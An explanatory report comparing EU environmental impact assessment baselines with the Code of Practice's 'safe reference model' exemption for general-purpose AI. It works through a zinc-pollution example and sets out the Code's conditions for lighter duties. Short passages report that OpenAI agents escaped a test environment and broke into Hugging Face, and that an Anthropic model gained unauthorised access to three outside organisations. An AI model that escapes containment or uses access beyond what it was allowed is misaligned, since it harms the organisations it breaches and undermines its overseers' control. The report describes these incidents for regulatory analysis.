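# Baselines in EU environmental impact assessment and the safe reference model in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

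## What a baseline is and what the two regimes assess

A baseline is the situation against which a change is measured. Regulators need one to separate the effects of a project or product from what would have happened anyway. European Union law uses baselines in two fields. A company that wants to build a motorway or a power station must describe the current environment and how it would probably change if the project were not built. This description is part of environmental impact assessment (EIA), in which a public authority examines a project's likely significant effects before authorising it. A company that releases one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that several of the largest developers have signed, sets out how to do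 so. The Code also lets a developer skip some of the work if its new model is no riskier than a suitable existing one, called the "safe reference model".

An environmental authority uses the comparison with a baseline to find out what effects a project would have, while an AI developer can also use it to determine how thorough a model's risk assessment must be.

### Marginal risk and absolute risk

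Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of attackers blacking out a large region each year is 4% without a certain AI model and 5% with it on the market. The model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a stated baseline, is 1 percentage point. The absolute risk, the total with no baseline subtracted, is 5%. The addition can accurately be made to sound large by calling it a 25% increase, or small by noting that four fifths of the risk already existed.

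The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A model that left the yearly chance at 4% but helped attackers keep the power off for a month instead of a day would also add risk, but comparing the two percentages would not show the increase.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the subtraction. Suppose that half of the 4% comes from earlier AI models, so that the chance would be 2% without modern AI. Compared with that world, AI has added 3 points, bringing the chance to 5%. The newest model's share of those 3 points depends on the order in which the models were released. If it is capable enough to make the older ones superfluous for an attacker, it would have added all 3 points had its developer released it first. Released last, it adds 1, even though the model and the resulting world are the same in both cases.

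People use comparisons like this to judge how much a thing changes the world, whether the resulting state of the world is acceptable, and how much scrutiny the thing needs. One pair of numbers is not enough to judge all three.

Marginal risk is the right measure of how much the model changes the risk. An authority that controls only this model can lower the yearly chance of a blackout from 5% to 4% by keeping the model off the market, but no further. Attributing the full 5% to the model would count attacks that would have happened without it.

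Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its absolute level and on a limit. If the public will tolerate a chance of up to 10%, a 5% risk is acceptable. If the limit is 4.5%, a model that raises the risk from 4% to 5% pushes it over the limit. If the limit is 3%, the risk was already too high before the model arrived, and the model makes it slightly worse. Environmental regulators are familiar with this last case, as when a factory discharges a very small amount of a pollutant into a river that already exceeds the legal concentration.

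The scrutiny a model needs before release depends on how bad the outcome could be and how certain it is that the addition is 1 point and not 6. That estimate comes from examining the model, so a regulator who relaxes the examination because the addition looks small is relying on a figure that a relaxed examination would have made less reliable. But if a developer has tested a model thoroughly and then releases a slightly altered version, repeating every test may be expensive and teach very little. That is a reasonable ground for lighter duties, as long as the new version really is a near-copy and the original tests were good.

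### Environmental impact assessment

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) has been part of European law since 1985, and the current text is Directive 2011/92/EU, which the EU amended in 2014. Some kinds of project, such as motorways and large thermal power stations, always need an assessment. Others, such as wind farms, need one if national authorities decide that significant effects are likely. The developer has experts write the report, which must include a "baseline scenario" (the Directive's term for the relevant aspects of the current state of the environment) and an outline of how that state would probably evolve without the project. The competent authority then consults environmental bodies, the public and, if effects would cross a border, neighbouring states. It reaches a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects, which it must take into account when it grants or refuses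 consent. This must all happen before building starts. The Directive does not set a level of harm at which the authority must refuse consent, and such limits come from other laws, such as those on water quality or protected habitats. EIA therefore deals mainly with how much a project would change the environment and leaves most of the judgement of whether that change is acceptable to the authority.

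### The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no permit stage for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", assesses its own model and decides whether to release it. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

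Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, humans losing control of a model, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, and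 report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the rules. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, remarked that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks leaves it unclear what a developer must do in practice. The Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and it was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

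A developer that has signed the Code (a Signatory) first writes a framework that defines the levels of risk it will accept as measurable tiers. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the estimates with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is too high, the Signatory adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It may proceed only when all the systemic risks are acceptable, and it explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a safety and security report, the Model Report. Ordinarily, then, the process requires no comparison with another model. However, the developer sets the tiers itself, and CSET found that companies had until then almost universally left their acceptable-risk thresholds undefined.

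Developers must comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool, so a Signatory can show that it complies by following the Code. Everyone else has to show it by other means. Under the Act's *Chapter 5*, a "presumption of conformity" comes from harmonised European standards, and until such a standard appears, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. CSET overstated the benefit of signing when it described it as that presumption. A Signatory that uses one of the Code's exemptions therefore has a good argument that it has met its duties, but no guarantee.

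As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office has sole authority over this part of the Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures,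 and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the power to fine developers of general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

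The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August; Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the right one, since his firm represents AI developers before the AI Office. Some requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Others went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The Code can exempt developers from duties including outside evaluation if their model is close enough to a safe reference model, so the replies may show how developers use that exemption.

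Two incidents in the summer of 2026 increased the AI Office's interest. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that a few weeks later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that investigations were only a possible later step. She said the AI Office had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday and was still studying their replies to the first round, and she admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

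It is unsettled whether the Act covers such incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come to market. Article 55, however, requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The outcome matters for any rule that compares released models, because a model can do harm before it reaches the market.

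*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, among other things. A developer's statement that its new model is no riskier than an older one is a declaration of this kind. In EIA the developer also writes the report, but an authority must examine it and the public can object to it before the project goes ahead.

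### A class of models that moves with the frontier

Comparison with other models starts in the AI Act, before the Code applies, because it determines which models carry the heavier duties. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models on record. The threshold is the best model of the day rather than a fixed level of danger, so it rises whenever somebody releases a better one. A model may have high-impact capabilities in one year and lack them two years later, even if it has not changed.

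Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 of the EU AI Act also uses training computation as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. In July 2025, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also decide to add a model to the class, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

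The 10²⁵ threshold is fixed until the Commission changes it. For now it conflicts with the definition, because as training runs grow, more models cross it, including some well behind the best. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it, but advances at the frontier are a reason to raise it.

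A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are measured against the most advanced models, so what counts as systemic can also change as those models improve. Suppose only the most advanced models have the ability that raises the yearly chance of a blackout from 4% to 5%. The risk is then systemic if it meets the rest of the definition. If a dozen cheap models have the same ability two years later, then on a literal reading the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though the yearly chance of a blackout has not fallen and may well have risen.

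There are reasons to draft the law so that its threshold moves with the frontier. Frontier developers are the first to encounter untested abilities, and they are few and have the money to meet heavy obligations. A fixed threshold would eventually cover universities and small firms whose models add nothing new. But this reasoning depends on somebody having dealt with the danger while it was new. If nobody did, the spread of an ability to many models is a poor reason to stop worrying about it.

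Appendix 2 of the Code applies similar reasoning to individual models inside the class. A Signatory may skip some duties for a model no riskier than a safe reference model, and may drop the security duties for a model less capable than an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Both rules raise the question of whether the risk a model adds to that of existing models is a sound basis for lighter duties.

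## The EU environmental directive: the environment now and without the project

EU law requires developers to survey the present state of the environment and, since 2014, also to project its future. Annex IV, point 3, of the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), as amended in 2014, requires the developer's report to describe the "relevant aspects of the current state of the environment (baseline scenario)" and to outline how that state would probably evolve without the project. The developer has to project "natural changes" only as far as it can assess them with "reasonable effort" from the environmental information and scientific knowledge available.

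### A survey and a projection

The Directive puts the words "baseline scenario" in brackets after the current state of the environment, so the term refers to the present, and the projection describes how the environment would change from there without the project. *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (Banfi, Lantieri and colleagues, 2017), the Commission's guidance on deciding what an assessment should cover, also defines the term as a description of the current status of the environment in and around the project's area.

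The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) for the proposal to amend the Directive uses "baseline" to mean a projection. Its section headed "The baseline scenario" covers how environmental effects, administrative costs and wider economic effects would develop if the Directive stayed as it was. Because "baseline" can also mean the current state of the environment, an EIA report can have a long chapter called "baseline" that contains no projection.

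Point 3 covers only the "relevant" aspects of the environment, drawn from the list in point 4 of the annex: population, human health, biodiversity, land, soil, water, air, climate, material assets, cultural heritage and landscape. A company planning a wind farm on a ridge needs good counts of birds and bats, but may need very little data on groundwater chemistry. For the future, the annex requires only an "outline", which is less than a full forecast. It does not quantify "reasonable effort", but the term probably doesn't require a developer to fund ten years of research before applying for consent, or allow it to ignore twenty years of published monitoring data for the river next to its site.

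The phrase "natural changes" is less clear. It could mean only processes such as erosion or the slow return of woodland to abandoned fields, or it could mean any well-founded change that would happen without the project, including the effects of human decisions such as a ban on a pesticide or a new sewage works upstream. The broader reading makes better sense, although the wording does not settle the matter. The comparison is meant to isolate the project's effects, and it cannot do so if the outline leaves out a sewage works that would change the river whether or not anybody built the project.

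### What changed in 2014

Before 2014, Annex IV required a description of the aspects of the environment that the project was likely to affect significantly. It did not require a description of how they would develop without the project. A separate 2001 directive on strategic environmental assessment already had such a requirement for public plans and programmes, like regional transport plans. The European Union's *Annex IV* (2014) replaced the whole annex and extended the requirement to individual projects.

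*Environmental Assessments of Plans, Programmes and Projects* (Lantieri, Lukacova et al., 2017) lists among the amendment's main changes a 90-day period for deciding whether a project needs an assessment, a minimum of 30 days for public consultation, and a duty to monitor projects with significant adverse effects. The amendment was also meant to make reports easier for the public to understand, especially on the current state of the environment and on alternatives to the proposal. Member states had until 16 May 2017 to put the changes into national law. The amendment kept the overall procedure, in line with the Commission's 2010 consultation, in which 56% of respondents favoured measures to improve EIA but over 60% opposed radical changes to the Directive's scope and structure.

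### Building the baseline

The work starts with scoping, in which the developer and the authority settle what the report should contain. The developer can ask the authority for a formal opinion on the contents. Banfi and colleagues include data collection in scoping, along with identifying the likely significant effects, the alternatives, and possible mitigation and monitoring measures. It makes sense to consider the plausible effects first, because they determine which data are relevant.

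The Commission's companion guidance on preparing the report groups baseline data into physical, biological, socio-economic and cultural information. Much of this data is already public, for example in member states' river basin management plans and in databases of species records. Fieldwork fills the gaps, and its results can depend on when it is done. A survey in November will miss most breeding birds. Rain washes pollutants off roads in bursts, so a monthly water sample taken in dry weather is little evidence of conditions during the hours that are worst for fish.

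The area to study depends on how far each effect could travel, and rarely matches the site boundary. Noise from a road may matter for a few hundred metres, while metals in its runoff may affect a reservoir many kilometres downstream. The period studied needs to match the project's life. Annex IV requires the report to cover short-term, medium-term and long-term effects, so comparing only the opening year would not be enough for a road that will carry traffic for decades. The figures with and without the project must also refer to the same year, or the comparison mixes the project's effects with other changes over time.

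To predict how the environment would change without the project, an analyst starts with the measured trend and then looks for its cause. Extending ten years of data in a straight line gives a poor forecast if the cause no longer operates. For example, a river that recovered quickly after a factory closed will recover more slowly as the remaining pollution runs out. The analyst then accounts for known changes, such as a warmer climate. If the evidence shows only the direction of change, the outline can state just the direction.

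Point 6 of Annex IV requires the report to describe the forecasting methods or evidence used, any difficulties in compiling the information, including gaps in knowledge, and the main uncertainties. A useful way to do this is to give a range of forecasts for the environment without the project, state the assumption that affects them most, and check whether the report's conclusion holds across the range.

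The projection of the environment without the project is used to measure the project's effects, while the alternatives in the report help people choose a design. Banfi and colleagues define alternatives as different ways of carrying out the project to meet an agreed objective, such as another route for a road. On that definition, leaving the road unbuilt does not count as an alternative, because it does not meet the objective. The Directive also does not tell a developer to assume that a competitor would build something similar. Mining companies have used that assumption to defend new coal mines.

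If the authority finds the baseline inadequate, it can require supplementary information or carry out its own examination.

### A road beside a recovering river

Suppose a government plans a main road beside a river. A metal works upstream closed decades ago and left zinc in the river bed. The water now contains 20 micrograms of zinc per litre (µg/l). Clean silt is burying the zinc in the bed, so the concentration in the water is falling by 0.8 µg/l a year. The legal limit is 14 µg/l. The road would open in 2030, and rain would wash enough tyre dust into the river to add 3 µg/l of zinc.

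| Year | Zinc without the road (µg/l) | Zinc with the road (µg/l) | Change since 2026 with the road | Effect of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20.0 | not yet open | none | none |
| 2030 | 16.8 | 19.8 | −0.2 | +3.0 |
| 2036 | 12.0 | 15.0 | −5.0 | +3.0 |

In 2036, zinc will be 15 µg/l with the road and 12 µg/l without it, so the road raises zinc by 25%. If the developer instead compares 2036 with today, zinc falls by 25%, from 20 to 15 µg/l, and the road looks harmless. The comparison with today is even more misleading in 2030, when the road opens. An inspector who finds 19.8 µg/l that year will see almost no difference from the 2026 survey, because the river's recovery offsets nearly all of the road's pollution.

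With the road, zinc in the river also reaches the limit later, in about 2037 instead of about 2033, if the recovery continues at the same rate. The delay is the road's addition divided by the yearly improvement, 3 ÷ 0.8, or nearly four years.

A more careful analyst might correctly calculate the road's effect as 3 µg/l from traffic and rainfall, but then add it to today's 20 and get the wrong level, 23. Her report would show the river breaking the limit with or without the road, so the road would seem to make no difference to compliance. In fact, by 2036 the river would meet the limit only if the road were not built.

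The error reverses when the environment is getting worse. If zinc started at 10 µg/l and rose by 0.4 µg/l a year for other reasons, it would reach 14 µg/l by 2036 without the road and 17 µg/l with it. Compared with today, the road would appear to cause an increase of 7 µg/l, more than twice its real contribution. Comparing a project with today's state therefore understates its harm in an improving environment and overstates it in a deteriorating one. A developer free to choose between the two comparisons could pick the one that made the project look less harmful. Point 3 removes part of that freedom by requiring both the description and the outline.

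The zinc figures for 2036 depend on how fast the river recovers. A large flood might stir up the old sediment and set the recovery back four years. Zinc would then be 15.2 µg/l without the road and 18.2 µg/l with it, and the river would fail either way. If silt buried the metal faster than expected, the figures might be 10 and 13 µg/l, and the river would pass either way. The road changes the legal outcome only in the middle case, so presenting that case alone would overstate what is known. The road adds 3 µg/l in all three cases, though this figure also depends on traffic and rainfall, which are uncertain.

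Once the road is open, the best way to check its effect is to sample the water just upstream and just downstream of it. The upstream sample shows what the river would be like without the road, so the difference between the samples shows the road's effect, as long as nothing else drains into that stretch. Comparing the downstream sample with the 2026 survey would again mix the road's effect with changes that would have happened without it.

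### Cumulative effects and existing problems

If every developer subtracts the baseline and reports only its own small addition, nobody reports the total. Point 5(e) of Annex IV addresses this by requiring the report to describe effects that result from the "cumulation of effects with other existing and/or approved projects". The report must take into account any existing environmental problems relating to the use of natural resources or to areas of particular environmental importance that the project is likely to affect.

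Suppose the authority has already approved a housing estate that will add 1 µg/l of zinc to the river and a warehouse park that will add 2, but neither has been built. On the broader reading of point 3, the projection for 2036 without the road becomes 15 µg/l instead of 12, and the river fails even without the road. The road then appears to make a bad situation only a little worse. Under point 5(e), however, the road's report can't treat the other two projects only as background. It has to consider the 6 µg/l that all three will add together, which would bring the river to 18 µg/l. The river would then have recovered by only 2 µg/l in ten years, when it could have recovered from 20 to 12.

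The existing condition of a place also affects how much harm an addition does. Three micrograms of zinc might make no noticeable difference in a clean river, yet kill the last mussels in one where zinc is already close to the limit they can tolerate. A report that gave only the addition would show the same number for both rivers. This is why "they were going to suffer anyway" is a weak defence for pollution in a degraded area, and why point 5(e) requires developers to consider the state of the area as well as the change.

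The clause covers existing and approved projects, so two developers who apply at the same time could each argue that the other's project does not yet count. It mentions only environmental problems related to areas of particular importance or the use of natural resources, which may not clearly include an ordinary polluted stream. It also requires developers to take these problems into account, but not to solve them.

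The Court of Justice has nevertheless required member states to consider cumulative effects when they decide whether projects need an assessment. In 1999 it ruled against Ireland, which had used size thresholds to make that decision for peat cutting. Each project stayed below the threshold and none had been assessed, although mechanised cutting was steadily destroying bogs of conservation value. The Court held that a member state may not set thresholds that ignore the cumulative effect of projects, because developers could then avoid the Directive by splitting their work into smaller projects.

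### No exemption and no approval

An EIA measures a project's effects against the baseline. A developer cannot avoid the assessment by showing that its project would add little to the baseline, because that comparison is part of the assessment. The developer has to gather the data and write the report before anyone knows that the road adds 3 µg/l.

Screening, in which the authority decides whether a project such as a wind farm needs an assessment, comes closest to an exemption, because the procedure can end there if the expected change is too small to matter. The authority must publish its decision, and the developer's own opinion that the addition is small is not enough. Changes and extensions to existing projects raise further problems, because an earlier permit can become part of the baseline.

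A favourable comparison with the baseline does not make a project's effects acceptable. The European Commission described the Directive in 2012 as essentially a "process directive", and the Directive does not require the authority to approve a project that adds 1 µg/l of a pollutant or refuse one that adds 5.

Other laws do set limits, and some are stricter where the environment is already in poor condition. Under the EU's Water Framework Directive, member states classify rivers by several indicators of quality and must prevent deterioration. In a 2015 case about deepening the river Weser in Germany, the Court of Justice held that a fall of one class in any single indicator counts as deterioration. If the indicator is already in the lowest class, any further worsening counts, because it has no lower class to fall to. Authorities must refuse a project that would cause deterioration unless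 it qualifies for an exemption.

### Stale surveys and shifting baselines

A baseline's accuracy depends on the survey behind it. If the road's developer described the present using a survey from 2021, when zinc was at 24 µg/l, the fall to 15 µg/l by 2036 would look like 9 µg/l instead of 5. Data on animals can go out of date sooner than data on water chemistry. If otters settle on a stretch of river a year after a survey found none, a report based on that survey will contain no plan to protect them.

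Even an accurate survey can mislead if people keep resetting the starting point. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the fish stocks it found at the start of its career. Stocks decline during that career and the next generation takes the smaller stocks as normal, so scientists gradually come to accept the disappearance of species.

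Project assessments can produce the same result. Suppose ten developers in turn each drain 5% of a district's remaining wetland, and each measures the loss against the wetland as it stands at the time. Each report correctly gives a loss of 5%, but together the projects drain about 40% of the original wetland (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Point 5(e) helps here, because the earlier drainage schemes are existing projects and the tenth report should count them. It helps less with losses from ordinary farming or fishing, which may never have been "projects" in the Directive's sense.

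One remedy is a fixed reference. Under the Water Framework Directive, regulators judge a river's ecology against the condition expected of a river of that type with little or no human disturbance. Choosing such a reference can be difficult, especially in landscapes that people have shaped for thousands of years. It would also be poorly suited to measuring one project's effects, because it would count the damage from every mill and factory since the industrial revolution as an effect of a new road. Regulators therefore need a recent baseline to measure what a project adds and an older one to judge how much has already been lost.

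The EU's own reporting does not show how often developers leave out the projection altogether. In 2012 the European Commission noted that the Directive had no formal reporting mechanism. The 2014 amendment introduced reports from member states every six years, but these cover things such as the number, average length and cost of assessments, not the contents of developers' environmental reports.

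### The proposal to speed up assessments

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (December 2025) would shorten environmental procedures without amending the EIA Directive. Annex IV would therefore keep its survey, its projection and its duty to consider cumulation, but some of the new rules would still affect how good a baseline is and how easily others can challenge it. The Commission produced no formal impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the matter was urgent.

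The Directive sets no age limit for the information in a report. The proposed regulation would entitle developers to use data up to five years old on three conditions: the report takes account of the conservation objectives of any protected Natura 2000 site concerned, no more recent data are available, and environmental conditions have not changed substantially in a way likely to influence the assessment.

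These conditions would exclude the 2021 zinc survey if a newer one existed, and probably also if the river had clearly improved. But without a new survey, there may be no evidence that it has improved. The condition that newer data be unavailable is also ambiguous. If it means only that nobody has collected any, a developer could meet it by not commissioning a survey. An authority could reasonably read it more strictly and ask whether the developer could have obtained newer data with modest effort. The text would be better if it required at least a short site visit to confirm that the old data still hold.

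The proposed deadlines would limit the time authorities have to check the baseline. The authority would have 30 days after the consultations to confirm that the information is complete. After that it could ask the developer for new information only with good reason, and it would have 90 days to reach its conclusion. In exceptional cases it could extend these deadlines by up to 30 days. The time the developer spends preparing its report would not count, so a developer could still spend a year sampling a river. An overworked authority would normally have 30 days to notice that the report lacks a projection of the environment without the project.

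Member states could also bar people from raising arguments in court that they had not raised during the administrative procedure, provided those people had the necessary information in time. A residents' group that discovered a flawed baseline only after the authority had approved the road might then be unable to challenge the baseline in court.

The proposal would also create a lighter procedure for changes to existing projects. ECOS, an environmental organisation that specialises in technical standards, warns in its position paper *Better, faster, stronger* (2026) that the Commission's text and the proposed amendments could create loopholes in this procedure. It asks for a compulsory assessment of cumulative effects when a developer modifies a project. Its first recommendation, however, is to delete the "toolbox" of faster procedures for projects in strategic sectors.

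Both legislative bodies have since taken positions. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced that the member states agreed theirs on 30 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects*, they want longer deadlines than the Commission proposed, so that authorities can complete every legally required step. They also want a closed list of "strategic" projects that qualify for the fastest procedures. They changed the rule on barring late arguments to align it with the Aarhus Convention, the UN treaty on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters.

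The European Parliament followed on 25 November. Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* records 367 votes in favour, 268 against and 25 abstentions. The European Environmental Bureau's *Weber’s EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right’s help* (2026) gives 376 in favour, so one of the two has probably transposed the digits. The Bureau, a federation of environmental groups that campaigned against the text, objects that two of the amendments would exempt certain projects from assessment, including some agricultural and livestock infrastructure. If that description is accurate and the amendments survive the negotiations, the developers of those projects would not have to establish a baseline at all, which would be a much bigger change than the rule on old data. The Bureau expects Parliament and the member states to reach a provisional agreement in early 2027.

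## The safe reference model in the EU Code of Practice

A favourable comparison with a safe reference model can excuse a Signatory from some of its duties under the Code, whereas a favourable comparison does not excuse a road developer from any part of an EIA. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the conditions in Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter.

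Appendix 2.1 defines the older model, the "safe reference model", and Appendix 2.2 defines the new one, the "similarly safe or safer model". Both definitions apply to one systemic risk at a time, so a new model can qualify as similarly safe or safer for cyberattacks but not for loss of control. The Code does not prohibit the developer from using a different reference model for each risk. Every Signatory must examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A Signatory may have to add others.

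### Which models can serve as the reference

A model can be a safe reference model if its developer placed it on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. A newer model can be one if its developer completed the Code's full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The AI Office need not have approved the report. The older models need no assessment under the Code, so calling them "safe" gives less assurance.

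Whatever the model's age, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, or its agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, the developer would have to reconsider whether the model could still serve as a reference. A developer could not meet this condition by ignoring press reports, because the grounds only have to be reasonable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

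The Signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as using tools) and safety mitigations. The Code assumes that a Signatory has this visibility into all its own models. It also assumes this for another company's model if the Signatory has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the model's parameters.

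### Why the reference is usually the developer's own model

Most competitors' leading models do not meet the visibility condition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs through apps and online interfaces, and keep the parameters and most details of the training secret. A competitor can send such a model questions and score the answers, but it cannot remove the safeguards to see what the model would do without them, and it may be unable to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. It could not carry out the full risk assessment, so the Code does not assume visibility. The Code does not rule out other ways of showing visibility, such as a confidential exchange of documents, but competitors have little reason to help each other in this way.

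Open-weight models are a partial exception. A competitor can experiment with their parameters, though the developers often publish little about the training data. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lets a developer count another company's model as visible if the developer has the model's weights and training details. The Code's assumption is stricter, because it covers only models for which the Signatory has everything the full assessment would need.

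In practice, a developer will usually compare a new model with one of its own earlier models. This lets the same staff run the same tests on both models with the safeguards off, and keeps the company from relying on a rival's product that it barely understands. The drawback is that one company supplies the evidence for both sides of the comparison.

The condition also favours established companies. A developer releasing its first model has no earlier model to compare it with, while a company with ten can choose among them. The Code does not require the company to choose the most recent or most similar model. The company will probably choose the most capable model that qualifies, since it is easier to stay below a high score than a low one.

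### The test for the new model

Once the developer has a reference model, it identifies the new model's systemic risks and writes scenarios describing how each harm could come about. The new model does not qualify if the developer can reasonably foresee a scenario materially different from those for the reference model. For example, an older model might help a criminal write malicious code, while a new one that can operate a computer could carry out the attack itself.

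The developer then compares the two models' scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The chapter's glossary does not define "light-weight", but the term presumably covers automated tests that take hours or days, not long studies with human volunteers. The new model must score no higher than the reference model "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor increase in capabilities that causes no material increase in risk, though such increases could add up over a series of models.

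The benchmark rule makes sense only for tests of ability, where a lower score suggests less danger. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a lower score is worse. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web copy that one of the chapter's vice-chairs maintains, has a longer version of the rule that requires benchmarks for both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The official text prevails, and it has only the word "relevant", so a developer could argue that a cyber benchmark is enough for cyber risk, even if the new model is much better at planning and reasoning in general. That argument is weak, because a model that plans better may also carry out attacks better.

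There must also be no known difference between the models that the developer could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. Relevant differences include those in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations. Limiting the first condition to known differences could reward a developer for not looking for others. Measure 3.2 limits this problem by requiring open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, as does the requirement to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty.

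The safety margin applies to the benchmark scores, the known differences and the developer's visibility into the reference model. It does not apply to the scenarios, although a developer can easily fail to imagine a way a new kind of model could cause harm.

The glossary defines "model" as a single version when two models are compared. Developers often offer several versions of a model, with different tools or safety filters, and an ordinary risk assessment under the Code covers all the versions that together create the risk. In a comparison, a favourable result for a version that can only hold a conversation would not apply to a version that can also run code.

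The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It describes the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That overstates what the Code requires, because the developer makes the judgement and nobody outside the company has to confirm it.

### What the developer may skip

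A similarly safe or safer model is exempt from all or part of four duties:

| Provision | Ordinary duty | Effect of the exemption | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | After release, give independent external evaluators free access to the model | No such access | Risk by risk |
| Appendix 3.5 | Have independent external evaluators test the model during the full risk assessment | Internal evaluation only | Risk by risk |
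| Measure 7.6 | Update the Model Report at least every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable | No six-monthly update | Only if the model qualifies for every identified systemic risk |
| Measure 10.2 | Publish summaries of the Model Report and the safety framework where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No published summary of the Model Report | Unclear; the framework summary is unnecessary only if all the developer's models qualify |

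Skipping independent testing before release may save a developer the most time. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search for evaluators. A developer that skipped both steps could release a model up to eight weeks earlier, depending on how much of the work it would otherwise have done in parallel. The Code separately exempts a developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified, but the developer must then take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

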